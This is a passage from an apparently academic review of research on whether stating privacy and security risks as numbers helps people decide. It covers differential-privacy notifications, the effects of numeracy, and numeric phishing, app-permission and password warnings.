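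The researchers calculated these frequencies from nine values of ε, from 0.01 to 10, and five sizes of data set, from 1,000 to 10 million people. Each combination appeared five times, in random order. They estimated the ε at which a person would refuse half the time. This threshold was 1.12 across all participants, 0.17 for messages, and 2.09 for medical records, although earlier research had suggested that people consider medical data more sensitive.

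The correlation between a person's threshold and their general privacy concern was −0.16. More concerned people tolerated less risk, and this is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006), but concern accounted for less than 3% of the variation in thresholds. Everyone in this experiment saw the risk as a number, repeatedly. If a number were enough to align people's choices with their general concerns, the correlation should have been much stronger. Pooling messages and medical records probably weakened it somewhat, but the large difference between the two also suggests that people's concerns depend on which data someone is asking for.

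In the manager study, Nanayakkara and colleagues asked participants, before they read about any protection, how worried they were that the manager would retaliate. The odds of sharing were 0.43 times as high among the somewhat concerned as among people who weren't worried at all, 0.31 times as high among the concerned and 0.19 times as high among the very concerned. If 80% of the unworried would share, about 43% of the very concerned would. A question about the particular danger thus seems to predict people's choices much better than a general questionnaire. The published analysis does not compare how strongly worry predicted sharing among readers of numbers and readers of words, which would test the argument for numbers.

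### Information or persuasion?

A notification informs people if it makes them more willing to share when the risk is small and less willing when it is large, whereas it persuades them if it pushes them in the same direction whatever the risk. Researchers can distinguish the two only by varying the strength of the protection, as Nanayakkara and colleagues did.

Participants said whether they would take part in the voluntary survey or, if it was compulsory, answer truthfully. The odds of agreeing were 2.45 times as high for people who read the odds text, and 1.93 times as high for people who saw the icon arrays, as for people who read only that noise would protect them. If half of the people who read only the words had agreed, about 71% of those who read the odds text and 66% of those who saw the icon arrays would have agreed.

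The increase in willingness to share does not show that the odds text informed anyone. The sample reports, which listed five possible results, had an even larger effect, with almost four times the odds of sharing, although participants had understood them worst. People can evidently become more willing to share without understanding the risk better.

The effect of ε is better evidence. Each additional unit of ε multiplied the odds of agreeing by 0.81. If 70% of people had agreed at ε = 0.1, about 51% would have agreed at ε = 4. People responded in the right direction. Readers of the words could not have done so, because their text was the same at every ε. But the response was modest, given that the number of reports out of 100 that would make the manager suspect an honest employee rises from 52 to 93.

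At ε = 4 the protection is almost worthless, so well-informed people should be nearly as reluctant to agree as the group whose company used no protection. Averaged over all values of ε, the odds of agreeing were 1.97 times as high for readers of the odds text as for that group. If willingness fell equally fast with every explanation as ε rose, the ratio would be about 2.7 at ε = 0.1 and 1.2 at ε = 4, which is roughly what we would expect of informed people. The same calculation gives about 1.8 at ε = 4 for readers of the sample reports, so they would still have been considerably more willing than the group without protection. These estimates are rough and have wide margins of error, but they suggest that the odds text mostly informed people and the sample reports partly persuaded them.

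The same figures imply that people who read about the protection in words were no more willing to share than people with no protection. The number may therefore seem better partly because the verbal description was unconvincing.

CityCar's customers donated slightly less often with the number in text than with words, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the contrast with the manager study. The manager study's odds text explained its numbers more fully and concerned a specific danger, a vindictive manager, whereas CityCar's customers had to imagine what could happen if someone learned where they had been.

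Some participants in the manager study used the numbers. One wrote that the chance of being suspected was "only slightly higher if I participate than if I don't". Others decided for other reasons, such as refusing to lie or hoping that an honest answer would improve conditions for their colleagues.

The choice of figure can also be a form of persuasion. Franzen, Müller-Birn and Wegwarth switched from 53% to 22% to prevent a misunderstanding, without changing ε. A company could make the same kind of switch to get more people to agree, using only correct figures.

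The experiment by Weiss and colleagues shows how strongly people can respond to a number when little else changes. Averaged over all participants, the share of refusals rose almost in step with ε (a correlation of 0.93). But participants took a median of about ten minutes to finish the whole study, which leaves less than three seconds for each decision. They saw so many frequencies that they could easily tell which were high and which were low, whereas a customer who sees a single figure in a pop-up has nothing to compare it with.

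The thresholds are also a poor guide for setting ε. The frequencies described "data misuse", but they were calculated for the risk that someone identifies a person's data. The thresholds also depended on the size of the data set, because it is harder to identify one person in a larger group. For a data set of 1,000 people, most participants would not share their messages at any ε, while for 10 million people the threshold was 3.01.

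### People who have already decided

A number cannot influence people who have made up their minds before they read it. To see how common this is, Smart and colleagues asked participants whether they would share their browsing history, both before and after explaining the protection. The second request seemed real. Those who agreed saw an upload progress bar and learned only at the end that the researchers had collected nothing.

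The researchers said they wanted to know which of 200 websites each person had visited, and that software would randomly change some of the answers before sending them. In their main experiment, 308 people read one of three explanations. Uber's did not mention how strong the protection was, Apple's gave ε without saying what it meant, and the researchers' own stated how many answers the software would change. That number was about 2 out of 200 with the weakest protection and about 98 with the strongest, which is close to replacing the answers with coin tosses.

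Seventy-six percent of participants gave the same answer both times, and most of the rest switched from yes to no. Neither the explanation nor the strength of the protection had a significant effect on sharing. Only nine people had refused at first and then read the clear explanation of the weakest protection, and none of them agreed to share. The researchers had hoped for this result, but a larger repeat of the experiment did not confirm their hypotheses.

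Some people who gave the same answer twice may have read the explanation carefully and found that it supported their first decision, so a repeated answer does not prove that they ignored it. Those who switched may have reacted to something other than the explanation, because the first question was hypothetical and the second seemed to start an upload. One participant who changed from yes to no called the upload "a little daunting".

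The reasons people gave are more informative. Across this experiment and an earlier one with 365 people, 82 said they had nothing to hide, 66 wanted to help the researchers and 46 trusted them or the survey platform. Only 40 said the protection reassured them. Another 33, mostly in the earlier experiment, worried about finishing the survey and getting paid. This is a problem of free choice, which no explanation of the risk can solve.

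In the CityCar pre-study, by contrast, only 38 of the 330 people analysed said they had known their choice before seeing the information. The researchers distrust these answers because participants could easily guess which reply would make them look conscientious. Asking people before and after, as Smart and colleagues did, is a better method.

Their result also fits other evidence that people pay less attention to the size of a risk when a choice seems real. In *Beyond the Privacy Paradox*, Adjerid, Peer and Acquisti (2018) distinguish objective risk, meaning how much protection people actually have, from relative risk, meaning how that protection compares with some reference point. Both influenced decisions, but objective risk mattered less in actual choices than in hypothetical ones, while relative risk mattered more. Hermes, Hillebrand and colleagues (2020) ran a replication with German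 students, reported in *Objective versus Relative Risk in Privacy Decision Making*, and found that both affected hypothetical choices but neither affected actual ones.

The two studies disagree about relative risk, but in both, objective risk had less influence on actual choices than on hypothetical ones. The experiments with CityCar, the manager and the 225 decisions were hypothetical, so they may exaggerate how much a number would affect people in an app.

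If relative risk matters, the comparison printed beside a number may influence people more than the number itself. A risk of 22% seems low next to a base risk of 20%, but high to a customer who remembers a figure of 15% in last year's notification. In an article about their study, Adjerid and his co-authors object that US privacy policy relies mainly on giving people information and some choice, and so ignores the subjective factors that shape what they do.

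The privacy paradox is the gap between people's stated concern about privacy and their behaviour. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) attributes this gap to the uncertainty people face when they decide, whereas other researchers often blame inconsistency. On this view, a worried customer who donates may be unable to foresee what will happen to the data, and a number for one of the risks removes only part of that uncertainty. Cofone therefore sees a new argument for the right to be forgotten, which lets people reconsider a disclosure when they learn of new risks. That remedy would come too late for much of CityCar's data, because the company cannot easily remove a customer's trips from statistics it has already published.

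## How statistical literacy changes the effect

The last premise of the argument for numbers is that they also work for people with weak numeracy. Numeracy covers a wide range of abilities, from seeing that 22% is more than 20% to working out how likely a disease is after a positive test result, so two studies of "low numeracy" may describe different kinds of people.

### Testing the skill or asking about it

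Researchers can measure numeracy by asking people to rate their own skill, for example with fractions, or by giving them problems to solve. Self-ratings are quick and don't embarrass anyone, but they partly measure self-confidence. A confident person may claim both to be good with percentages and to have understood a notification.

Both CityCar studies used problems from the Berlin Numeracy Test, which Cokely, Galesic and colleagues (2012) introduced in *Measuring Risk Literacy*. The first question describes a town of 1,000 people, 500 of whom sing in a choir. The choir includes 100 men, and the 500 people outside it include 300. Participants must work out how likely it is that a man picked at random sings in the choir.

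The town has 400 men, and 100 of them sing, so the answer is 25%. People who answer 20% have divided the 100 male singers by all 500 singers, which gives the share of singers who are men. They have used the wrong reference class, a mistake readers could also easily make with CityCar's "26 out of 50 statistics".

In this adaptive test, each answer determines the next question. People who get the choir question wrong move on to an easier one about a five-sided die. If they fail that too, they are placed at the lowest of four levels, and if they solve it, at the second-lowest. People who solve the choir question get a harder problem about a loaded die, and those who solve it reach the highest level. Those who fail it get a question about poisonous mushrooms, and reach the highest level if they solve it or the second-highest if they don't. Everyone at the two middle levels has therefore solved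 exactly one problem, so these levels are closer together than one would expect from their names.

In the first CityCar study, Franzen and colleagues counted 175 people at the lowest level of statistical literacy, 47 at the second-lowest, 39 at the second-highest and 82 at the highest. The test should produce four equal groups among university-educated people, but only about half of Mechanical Turk workers have a degree. With 51% of the sample at the lowest level, the test could not distinguish people who struggle with any percentage from people who only find conditional probabilities hard. Notification writers would most like to know about the first group.

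### Where numeracy improved understanding

Numeracy, as measured by tests, seems to help mainly when people have to use the figures. In the manager study, Nanayakkara and colleagues measured numeracy with questions from an older, easier scale, which asks, for instance, whether 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 is the biggest risk. After adjusting for age, gender and education, they found that more numerate people scored higher on the two statements about the manager's suspicions, one of which required a small calculation. The coefficient was 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.52) on a test with a maximum score of 2.

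In the first CityCar study, numeracy had no significant effect on objective understanding. The study's four statements required no arithmetic, and people at every level of numeracy did badly, so there was little variation for numeracy to explain.

The students in Berlin who read about a school's drug survey took a numeracy test and rated their own skill. Among the 78 who finished, Nuñez von Voigt and colleagues found no correlation between tested numeracy and objective understanding of differential privacy, although they claim one in their summary of findings. The students were all fairly numerate, and a correlation is hard to detect in such a narrow range. Level of education did correlate with objective understanding (r = 0.285).

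In the second CityCar study, Franzen, Müller-Birn and Wegwarth found that linked sliders significantly improved recall of the 22% risk among people at the two higher levels of numeracy (p = 0.02 and 0.03), but not among those at the two lower levels. The improvement was large, at 1.66 standard deviations for the second-highest level and 0.84 for the highest.

Adding an icon array to the sliders removed most of this benefit, and only people at the highest level still came close to the correct answer. With the icon array alone, people at the second-highest level gave an average answer of about 80%. The researchers suspect that some of them reported the share of circles that did not stand for the risk, and that the array distracted people from the sliders.

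These results come from small groups. Dividing 378 people among five interfaces and four levels leaves an average of 19 in each combination, and the middle levels probably had far fewer if the sample was as uneven as in the first study.

### Confidence at the four levels

Poor understanding does less harm if people notice it. In their abstract, Franzen and colleagues report that several of their notifications, including the one in words, put people with low numeracy at a disadvantage because they "appear overconfident". The researchers fear that such people will share data more often without looking for the information they need.

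The statistical support for this is one interaction, a sign that the effect of a notification depended on the reader's numeracy. It appeared at the second-lowest numeracy level, for the notification that gave the risk as 52% and the base risk as 50% (p = 0.0248). The following table shows what the published regression coefficients imply for men with medium privacy concern, the study's reference group.

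| Numeracy | Felt understanding, words (1 to 7) | Felt understanding, 52% with base risk (1 to 7) | Correct answers, words (out of 4) | Correct answers, 52% with base risk (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5.69 | 5.50 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Second-lowest | 5.64 | 6.21 | 1.45 | 1.57 |
| Second-highest | 5.09 | 4.00 | 1.79 | 1.45 |
| Highest | 5.74 | 4.17 | 1.61 | 1.54 |

With the percentage, people at the two lower levels of numeracy felt much surer than people at the two higher levels. With words, the least and most numerate people felt equally sure, so these results give little support to the claim that the verbal version misleads less numerate people in particular.

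The significant result is also fragile. Only 47 people were at the second-lowest level, fewer than seven per notification on average. The model contained 18 interactions between numeracy and the notifications, and only this one had a p-value below 0.05. If numeracy made no difference and the 18 tests were independent, there would be a 60% chance of at least one such result. The largest difference in the table, 6.21 versus 4.00, is between two groups of people who had all solved exactly one numeracy problem.

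There is better evidence that more numerate people felt less sure they had understood the notifications. In an appendix analysis of all the notifications, felt understanding fell as numeracy rose (p = 0.0007), while numeracy had no significant effect on objective understanding. More numerate people may have been quicker to notice that something was missing or odd, such as the claim that guessing "would" reveal a visit in 50% of the statistics.

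Carelessness is another possible explanation. People who rush through a survey for pay are likely to fail the numeracy problems and to click "agree" when asked whether they understood. They would then appear to have low numeracy and high confidence, whatever their real ability. The attention checks removed the most careless participants, but some careless ones probably remained.

Some highly numerate people also underestimated their understanding. The researchers listed 14 outliers who rated their own understanding very low, and eight of them were at the highest level of numeracy. Those eight answered an average of 2.4 of the four questions correctly, compared with 1.74 in the whole sample.

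The other experiments do not show the same pattern. Nanayakkara and colleagues found no significant link between tested numeracy and felt understanding, although the confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.60 to 1.87) is compatible with a moderate effect in either direction. Among the students, felt understanding rose with self-rated numeracy (r = 0.299, p = 0.008). This does not contradict the CityCar result, because a self-rating and a test measure different things. Confident students may have rated both their numeracy and their understanding higher.

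### The Dunning–Kruger effect

Franzen and colleagues compare their pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect. Dunning and Kruger argued that unskilled people also lack the skill to recognise how unskilled they are. In their 1999 studies, people in the bottom quarter on tests of humour, grammar and logic ranked at about the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at about the 62nd.

Critics object that such a gap can arise even if everyone judges themselves equally badly. Suppose all participants place themselves at the 60th percentile. The bottom quarter, whose true average is 12.5, will overestimate their rank by 47.5 points, and the top quarter, whose true average is 87.5, will underestimate theirs by 27.5. A chart of these results would look much like the famous one, although no group has more insight than another. Chance adds to the gap, because people who had bad luck on the test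 end up in the bottom quarter with a score below their real ability.

In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Is (Mostly) a Statistical Artefact*, Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) compared the measured intelligence of 929 people with their own estimates of it. Using methods that avoid the statistical artefact, they found no sign that less intelligent people judged themselves less accurately. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) defend a weaker version of the effect in *A Rational Model of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, finding that low performers are somewhat worse at telling whether their answers are right.

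This dispute alone does not explain away the CityCar result. The researchers grouped people by a separate numeracy test, not by how well they had understood the notification, so the artefact cannot produce a fall in confidence as numeracy rises. But the comparison with Dunning and Kruger also fits poorly, because their effect requires the overconfident group to perform worse at the task they are judging, and here the least numerate understood the notification about as well as the most numerate. Nuñez von Voigt and colleagues say their results do not match the effect either, and suggest their students may have been too similar and too well educated to show it.

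Franzen and colleagues call their results "hypothesis-generating", which is fair because only one of 18 interactions was significant. That description is hard to reconcile with the firmer wording of their abstract and their warning that existing notifications widen the gap between people who can manage their privacy and people who cannot. Testing the hypothesis would require far more people at the middle levels and a prediction made in advance about which notifications produce the pattern.

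### Who donates when the risk is a number

The first CityCar study could not show whether less numerate people share too much, because its participants made no decisions. In the second, Franzen, Müller-Birn and Wegwarth found that when the interface gave the risk as a number in text, people with the lowest level of numeracy donated data significantly less often than people with the highest (p = 0.02). The icon array without sliders showed a similar trend.

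The relationship between numeracy and donating was significantly different with the number in text than with words, with sliders alone, or with sliders and an icon array. The odds ratio for donating, comparing the most numerate people with the least numerate, was about 12 times as large with the number in text as with words. The groups were small, so the true difference could be much smaller.

Highly numerate people had good reason to donate if they noticed that the risk rose only from 20% to 22%. Less numerate people may have paid more attention to the 22%, taken it as the risk added by donating, and been frightened rather than informed by it. The study used only strong protection, so it cannot show whether highly numerate people would also be the first to decline when the protection is weak.

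Overall donation rates hardly differed between the interfaces, so this result does not show in the average. It could still affect the city's plans, because if numerate customers donate more often, their trips will be over-represented in the statistics used to decide where new buses run.

Less numerate people also seemed less satisfied with what they were offered, whichever interface they saw. People at the lowest level of numeracy gave it an average of 2.59 out of 7 for how well it met their privacy needs, compared with 3.47 at the highest level. People who wrongly believed they had everything they needed would probably have given higher ratings.

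### Do numbers help less numerate patients?

None of the privacy experiments tested whether less numerate people understand the size of a risk better from numbers or from words, but medical researchers have tested this. For *Numbers Matter to Informed Patient Choices* (2014), Peters, Hart and colleagues asked 905 US adults to imagine that a doctor had prescribed them a drug for high cholesterol. Some read about its side effects without numbers, and others saw the risks as percentages or frequencies, with or without a verbal label.

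Among less numerate people, 69% overestimated the risks without numbers and 18% did so with them. Among more numerate people, the figures were 66% and 6%. Numbers therefore helped less numerate people almost as much as the others. The gap between the groups grew from 3 to 12 percentage points because both were about equally badly informed without numbers. This wider gap is a poor reason to withhold numbers, since less numerate patients would be much worse informed without them.

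The effect on decisions was less uniform. Numbers made participants more willing to take the drug, but the effect was weaker among less numerate people who were middle-aged or older. These participants may have understood the figure but given it little weight, or relied on something else, such as trust in the doctor.

Less numerate people also react more strongly to the way a number is written. In *Numeracy and Decision Making* (2006), Peters, Västfjäll and colleagues asked people to judge how likely a psychiatric patient was to become violent after leaving hospital. Less numerate people saw less risk when told that 10% of similar patients became violent than when told that 10 out of 100 did, whereas the format made little difference to highly numerate people. Less numerate customers might therefore react differently to "52%" and "26 out of 50" even if the average reaction is the same.

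In the same paper, highly numerate people mistakenly rated a bet with a small chance of winning $9 as more attractive if it also carried a large chance of losing 5 cents, apparently because $9 looked good next to a 5-cent loss. Numerate customers who compare 22% with 20% may likewise be so impressed by the small difference that they forget to ask what a hospital visit would reveal.

The findings on side effects give the fifth premise some support, but they apply only partly to privacy. A patient who reads that a drug gives 10% of people a headache needs to understand one figure, whereas CityCar's customer also has to subtract a base risk from an upper limit. Numeracy probably matters more for the customer's task.

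### Helping readers with weaker skills

The medical case for icon arrays is that people can see a proportion without calculating it. Nanayakkara and colleagues chose them for the manager study partly because earlier work had found they sometimes help less numerate people judge how much a treatment reduces a risk. The arrays did well on average, but the researchers estimated a single effect of numeracy for all their explanations, so we cannot tell from their results whether the arrays narrowed the gap between more and less numerate people. Since CityCar's array confused even fairly numerate people, designers should not assume that a picture will help those who struggle with percentages.

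Franzen and colleagues suggest two other remedies. A company could choose the notifications for which the confidence pattern was weakest, but the study was too small to identify them reliably. Or it could give people a short numeracy questionnaire and tailor the notification to the result, cautioning those who score low and affirming those who score high.

Affirming the most numerate people would be a mistake, because they answered fewer than half of the questions correctly and their doubts were justified. Cautioning the least numerate could also do harm if they already overestimate the risk, as the donation results suggest. The researchers acknowledge that steering people in this way introduces a bias, and argue that the measured effect of numeracy shows how much steering is needed to counteract it. But that effect appeared in one experiment and not in the next, so it cannot establish the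 amount needed.

Tailoring the explanation would be safer than trying to change people's confidence. Less numerate customers could see the increase already calculated ("2 more correct guesses in 100"), while others could see both percentages. Everyone would receive the same facts, so a customer who got the wrong version would lose little.

Showing people different versions would require the company to know who needs which one. The Berlin test takes two or three questions, each of which needs some calculation, whereas CityCar's participants spent about 20 seconds on the whole decision. Because the test is so short, it also misclassifies some people. One slip on the choir question rules out both upper levels, however skilled the person is.

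The test would also create a new privacy risk. A record showing that a customer struggles with percentages would be useful to anyone selling expensive loans or insurance, and the customer would have to hand it over before deciding whether to trust the company. The app could calculate the score on the phone and delete it immediately, but customers would have to trust that it did.

A numeracy test could also be humiliating. People who only want a ride would have to take a maths test, and those who failed might realise from the simpler text what the company had concluded about them. A link to a worked explanation, open to everyone, would avoid both the humiliation and a record of test results. But people would have to realise they needed it, and hardly any of CityCar's participants opened the extra explanations they were offered. A single question about the notification itself would be a better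 check than a numeracy test, because it would catch both customers who cannot work with percentages and numerate customers who misread the sentence.

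## Numbers in warnings about phishing, apps and passwords

Security warnings have no formula like the one behind CityCar's percentages. To put a number on a suspicious email, a mail program has to use past messages, other people's reports or its own scoring rules, and each measures something different.

| Quantity | How a warning might print it | What the reader still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
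| Detector accuracy | "This filter is 98% accurate" | How likely this message is to be phishing |
| Probability of harm | "32% of messages flagged like this one are phishing" | What a successful attack would cost |
| Count | "12 people have reported this email" | How many people received it |
| Risk score | "Risk: 4 out of 5" | What a point on the scale stands for |
| Crack time | "3 years to crack this password" | How fast the attacker can guess |

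### From a 95% catch rate to a 32% risk

Suppose a company's employees receive 10,000 messages, 100 of which are phishing. A detector catches 95% of the phishing messages and wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 genuine ones. It flags 95 phishing messages and 198 genuine ones, 293 in all. Only 32% of the flagged messages are phishing, so an employee who sees a warning is probably looking at a genuine message.

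The detector's maker could truthfully advertise that it catches 95% of phishing messages, that it classifies 98% of all messages correctly, or that 32% of its warnings are right. People might call any of these figures its accuracy, but only the 32% is the probability that the employee's flagged message is phishing. The 98% is particularly flattering, because a detector that never flagged anything would classify 99% of these messages correctly.

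In general, if b is the share of messages that are phishing, s the share of phishing messages the detector catches and f the share of genuine messages it wrongly flags, Bayes' rule gives

P(phishing, if flagged) = b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·f)

The result depends heavily on b, the share of messages that are phishing. If only 0.1% of messages were phishing, 4.5% of this detector's warnings would be correct, and if 10% were, 84% would be. The same software could therefore need very different warnings in a quiet private inbox and in a bank's payments department.

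The share of correct warnings also depends more on false alarms than on missed attacks. If the detector caught all 100 phishing messages, the share would rise only from 32% to 34%. If it wrongly flagged 1% of genuine messages instead of 2%, the share would rise to 49%.

Unlike CityCar, which could not measure its base risk, a mail provider can investigate the messages it flagged last month and count how many were phishing, though somebody has to decide which ones were. *BadDomains* describes a system that looks for phishing among newly registered web domains. Between April and July 2025, it correctly identified 59 phishing domains and flagged another 94 that were not on the official warning list of CERT.PL, Poland's computer emergency team. Judged against that list, 39% of its detections were correct.

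When the researchers checked the 94 domains with two analysis services, 16 showed signs of phishing. Counting those as correct raises the figure from 39% to 49%. A warning based on this system could have given the risk as either number, depending on who decided what counts as phishing.

### Experiments on detector accuracy

Nguyen, Jensen and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of features in a crowdsourced phishing warning system*, tested warnings built from other users' reports. They showed 438 participants a series of emails with warnings from a mock system, and varied the number of reports, their source, the accuracy rate of the warnings and whether people learned that rate. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) note in an appendix to *Breaking Bad Email Habits* that the participants were undergraduates who each judged ten emails in a laboratory. Each of the four features had two versions,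 so there were 16 combinations with about 27 people in each. Estimates of a feature's overall effect use more people, because they compare one half of the sample with the other.

The accuracy rate mattered most. With more accurate warnings, participants caught more phishing emails, misjudged fewer genuine ones, followed the warnings more often and felt less anxious. The number of reports and their source had little effect alone but mattered in combination with other features.

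People who follow warnings that are usually right will make better decisions even if nobody tells them the accuracy rate, so this result does not show that companies should print it. The experiment separately compared telling people the rate with not telling them. No group read a phrase such as "usually right" instead.

In another 2021 experiment, Chen, Zahedi, Abbasi and Dobolyi had 865 people judge ten banking or pharmacy websites with the help of a detection tool. They studied trust calibration, meaning how well people's trust in the tool matched what it could do. According to Hydari and colleagues, more accurate tools improved calibration, more severe consequences worsened it, and the tool's speed had no significant effect. People with well-calibrated trust relied on the tool more, and those who relied on it more were better at avoiding phishing sites. This experiment also compared better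 and worse detectors and did not test numbers against words.

Chen, Mishler and colleagues (2018), in *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*, come closer to testing a printed figure. In two experiments, people looked for phishing emails with the help of a detector. The researchers varied the detector's reliability, whether participants read a description of that reliability, and whether they received feedback that let them learn it for themselves. Feedback brought both people's use of the detector and their reported trust in it closer to its actual reliability. The description raised only their reported trust.

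A later online experiment with 510 Mechanical Turk workers gave a detector's reliability as an exact percentage. The participants classified 20 emails with help from the detector, which was right either 60% or 90% of the time. Feedback and the more reliable detector each made their decisions significantly more accurate, but stating the percentage alone did not.

In that experiment, the detector's errors were all false alarms for some participants and all missed phishing emails for others. People agreed with the detector less often when it raised false alarms. When the unreliable detector missed phishing emails, people agreed with it too often, though feedback reduced this.

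A single reliability figure does not show this difference. Suppose 10 of the 20 emails are phishing and the detector classifies 18 correctly. If both errors are false alarms, it flags 12 emails and 83% of its warnings are right. If both errors are misses, it flags 8 emails and all of its warnings are right, but two phishing emails arrive without a warning. Both detectors are "90% reliable", but a user should be sceptical of warnings from the first and should not assume that emails the second leaves unflagged are safe.

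Laboratory studies may also make accuracy figures look more useful than they are in an ordinary inbox. Phishing often makes up a large share of the emails participants see, because a study with one attack in a hundred messages would take far too long. In one experiment that Hydari and colleagues summarise, 7 of the 10 emails were phishing. With that mix, 99% of the warnings from the detector in the worked example would be right. Participants who mistook the detector's 95% catch rate for the chance that a flagged email is phishing would therefore be only slightly off, but employees who made the same mistake at work would overestimate the risk by a factor of three.

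Accuracy still matters to users. In a 2015 study with 120 participants, which Hydari and colleagues also summarise, people visited 37% to 41% of phishing sites when they used a new, more accurate detector, compared with 60% to 82% when they used older tools. Improving the detector probably helps people more than describing it. SoS-VO's *Phishing for Billions*, a summary of work by Steelman, Schuetz and Syler, reports that people rely more on accurate anti-phishing tools but also want to know how the tools work, which an accuracy figure doesn't explain.

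### Counts of reports and of data accesses

The warning "12 people have reported this email" states a fact that doesn't depend on a model or assumptions about the attacker. People may find it easier to believe than a computer-generated percentage. But it omits the total number of people who received the email, so readers can't use it to calculate a risk.

Hydari and colleagues analysed records from a university where staff reported 5.6% of the simulated phishing emails they received. At that rate, a phishing email would get about one report if sent to 20 people and about 1,100 if sent to 20,000. The email to 20 people may be more dangerous, because an attacker who writes to so few has probably tailored the message to them. The number of reports is also lowest when the first people open the message, and they need the warning most.

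The number of reports also depends on people's incentives to report. Three laboratory experiments with 568 participants, again in Hydari and colleagues' appendix, tested a reporting system with points and leaderboards. Rewards led people to report more phishing emails, but also more genuine ones, and penalties reduced reports of both. If a company started rewarding reports, the counts in its warnings would rise even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

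A phone can also count how often an app has used a permission. For example, it might tell the user that a weather app has read the phone's location 4,000 times in two weeks. This count describes the user's own phone and app, which an estimate based on other people can't do, but it doesn't measure the probability of harm. An app that reads the location once and sells it may do more damage than one that reads it 4,000 times to update a forecast. The count may still be useful for consent because it can reveal a practice the user never expected, which is closer to discovering an unknown risk than to estimating its size.

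### Risk scores for apps

Android has long relied on users to judge whether an app's permissions are appropriate, although many neither notice nor understand them. In *Using Statistical Information to Communicate Android Permission Risks to Users*, Kraus, Wechsung and Moller (2014) proposed giving users statistics that would be easier to understand. For example, users might learn that an app requests more permissions than nine out of ten similar apps. This gives them the comparison that CityCar's customers lacked, but an unusual app isn't necessarily harmful. And if most torch apps collect too much data, a torch app with an average number of permissions will look harmless.

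Gates, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Effective Risk Communication for Android Apps*, condensed each app's permissions into one risk score. Adding the score significantly improved people's choice of apps and could also make them more curious about security. The researchers compared having the score with not having it, so a short verbal summary might have worked as well.

The researchers also tested different ways of presenting this information, with the result given in the headline of Campus Technology's *For Mobile Users, Positive Safety Messages More Effective Than Security Warnings* (2014). A high safety score and a low risk score can describe the same app, so people were reacting to more than the information in the score. This is useful if the aim is to steer people towards safer apps, but it complicates informed consent, because someone has to choose between two equally accurate scores,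 and the choice affects what people install.

Like ε, a score has no unit. An app with a score of 4 isn't necessarily twice as risky as one with a score of 2. The scale's designer also decides how much access to contacts counts compared with access to text messages, so users who care about only one of these can't tell from the total whether the app has that access.

In *Display of Major Risk Categories for Android Apps*, Moore, Ge and colleagues gave apps separate risk scores for personal privacy, device stability and monetary loss. A higher risk score in any category made people less likely to choose the app. Separate scores let people follow their own priorities, so they suit informed consent better than a single total. To show that people use the scores this way, researchers would need to ask them beforehand what worries them and check whether they give more weight to the matching score.

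Timing may matter as much as format. According to *Too Much Too Late*, the usual permission warnings communicate risk poorly during installation. Its experiment with 480 people therefore tested risk cues and privacy reminders while people were choosing between apps. Someone who has already pressed "install" has less reason to think about a risk score than someone still comparing apps.

### How long a password would last

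Password meters can give the time an attacker would need to guess a password. This looks like the most concrete of all security numbers, since everyone understands the difference between three seconds and three centuries. It comes from dividing the number of guesses by the attacker's speed:

crack time = guesses needed / guesses per second

Suppose an attacker would reach a password after 10 billion guesses. If the website allows 10 guesses per second, this takes about 32 years. If the attacker has stolen the website's password file and can test 10 billion guesses per second on their own computers, it takes one second. The user doesn't know which attack to expect or how well the website protects its file.

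The number of guesses is uncertain too. Attackers try common passwords and their obvious variations first, so a formula that counts only length and types of characters will greatly overrate a password such as "Summer2026!". A reused password may need only one guess if another website has leaked it. Crack time is also irrelevant if the user types the password into a phishing page.

A crack time based on a slow attacker can make the risk look too small, unlike CityCar's upper limit, which could make it look too large. If a meter assumed a very fast attacker instead, many reasonable passwords would look hopelessly weak.

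There is also some evidence that claims about risk influence people less when they can't see the attack. In a field experiment summarised by Hydari and colleagues, Jensen, Durcikova and Wright (2021) gave 138 university members training with claims that their susceptibility was either high or low, and followed them for 11 weeks. The claims did not change people's stated intentions, but they significantly affected whether people avoided phishing attacks. They did not significantly affect whether people took precautions against password cracking. The researchers attribute the difference to how visible the two threats are. A phishing email arrives in the inbox, whereas an attacker can work through a stolen password file without the owner noticing. The experiment compared strong claims with weak ones, so it doesn't show whether a number would have persuaded people to choose better passwords.

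Explaining why a password is weak may be more useful than estimating how long it would take to crack. Carreira, Ferreira and Mendes (2025) conclude in *A Systematic Review of Security Communication Strategies* that password meters which explain why a password is weak or strong change what users do. From an estimate of "three hours", users can learn only that they should change something about their password. They know what to change if they read that it contains a common word and a year.

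### Reasons instead of probabilities

Browsers, mail programs and phone services mostly use words in their warnings, such as calling a website deceptive or a caller a likely scam. Bodenberger and Thommes found that the readers they tested took "likely" to mean a 69% chance on average. If a service used that word for every item flagged by the detector in the worked example, it would overstate the risk by a factor of two.

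Recent research on phishing warnings has mainly tried to improve their wording. In *Explain, Don't Just Warn!* (2025), people whose warnings explained what was suspicious understood the signs of phishing better than people who received generic warnings. They also identified threats more accurately, even when they later had no warning. The improvements were largest among people who knew least about security, the group that numbers are least likely to help.

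*Judging Phishing under Uncertainty* similarly reports that advice about a particular email worked better than generic advice. In an online survey, 489 people judged emails with and without guidance. Some received generic advice, some correct advice about the particular email, and others advice with the kinds of mistakes an automated system makes.

Language models can write such explanations for each email. *APOLLO* (2024) compared four warnings produced this way with existing ones, including those of Chrome, Firefox and Edge. The differences from the browsers' warnings were mostly small. With one of the four generated warnings, 61.9% of users chose the safest action, and larger shares did so with the other three.

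These experiments only compared wordings with each other, so a probability might have worked just as well. But users can check a reason against what they know, which they can't do with a probability. An employee warned that the sender's address doesn't belong to the parcel company can look at the address. A figure of "32%" would mean that about one in three such messages is phishing, without giving the employee a way to tell whether this one is.

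In *URL Inspection Tasks*, Lain, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2025) tested how much such a check can achieve. They asked 2,673 people in the United States, Germany and Japan to play an employee with 15 minutes to deal with a mailbox. Whenever they clicked a link in an email, some participants had to pick the website's domain (such as example.com) from a list, highlight it in the address or type it out. If the answer didn't match the link's real destination, they saw a warning.

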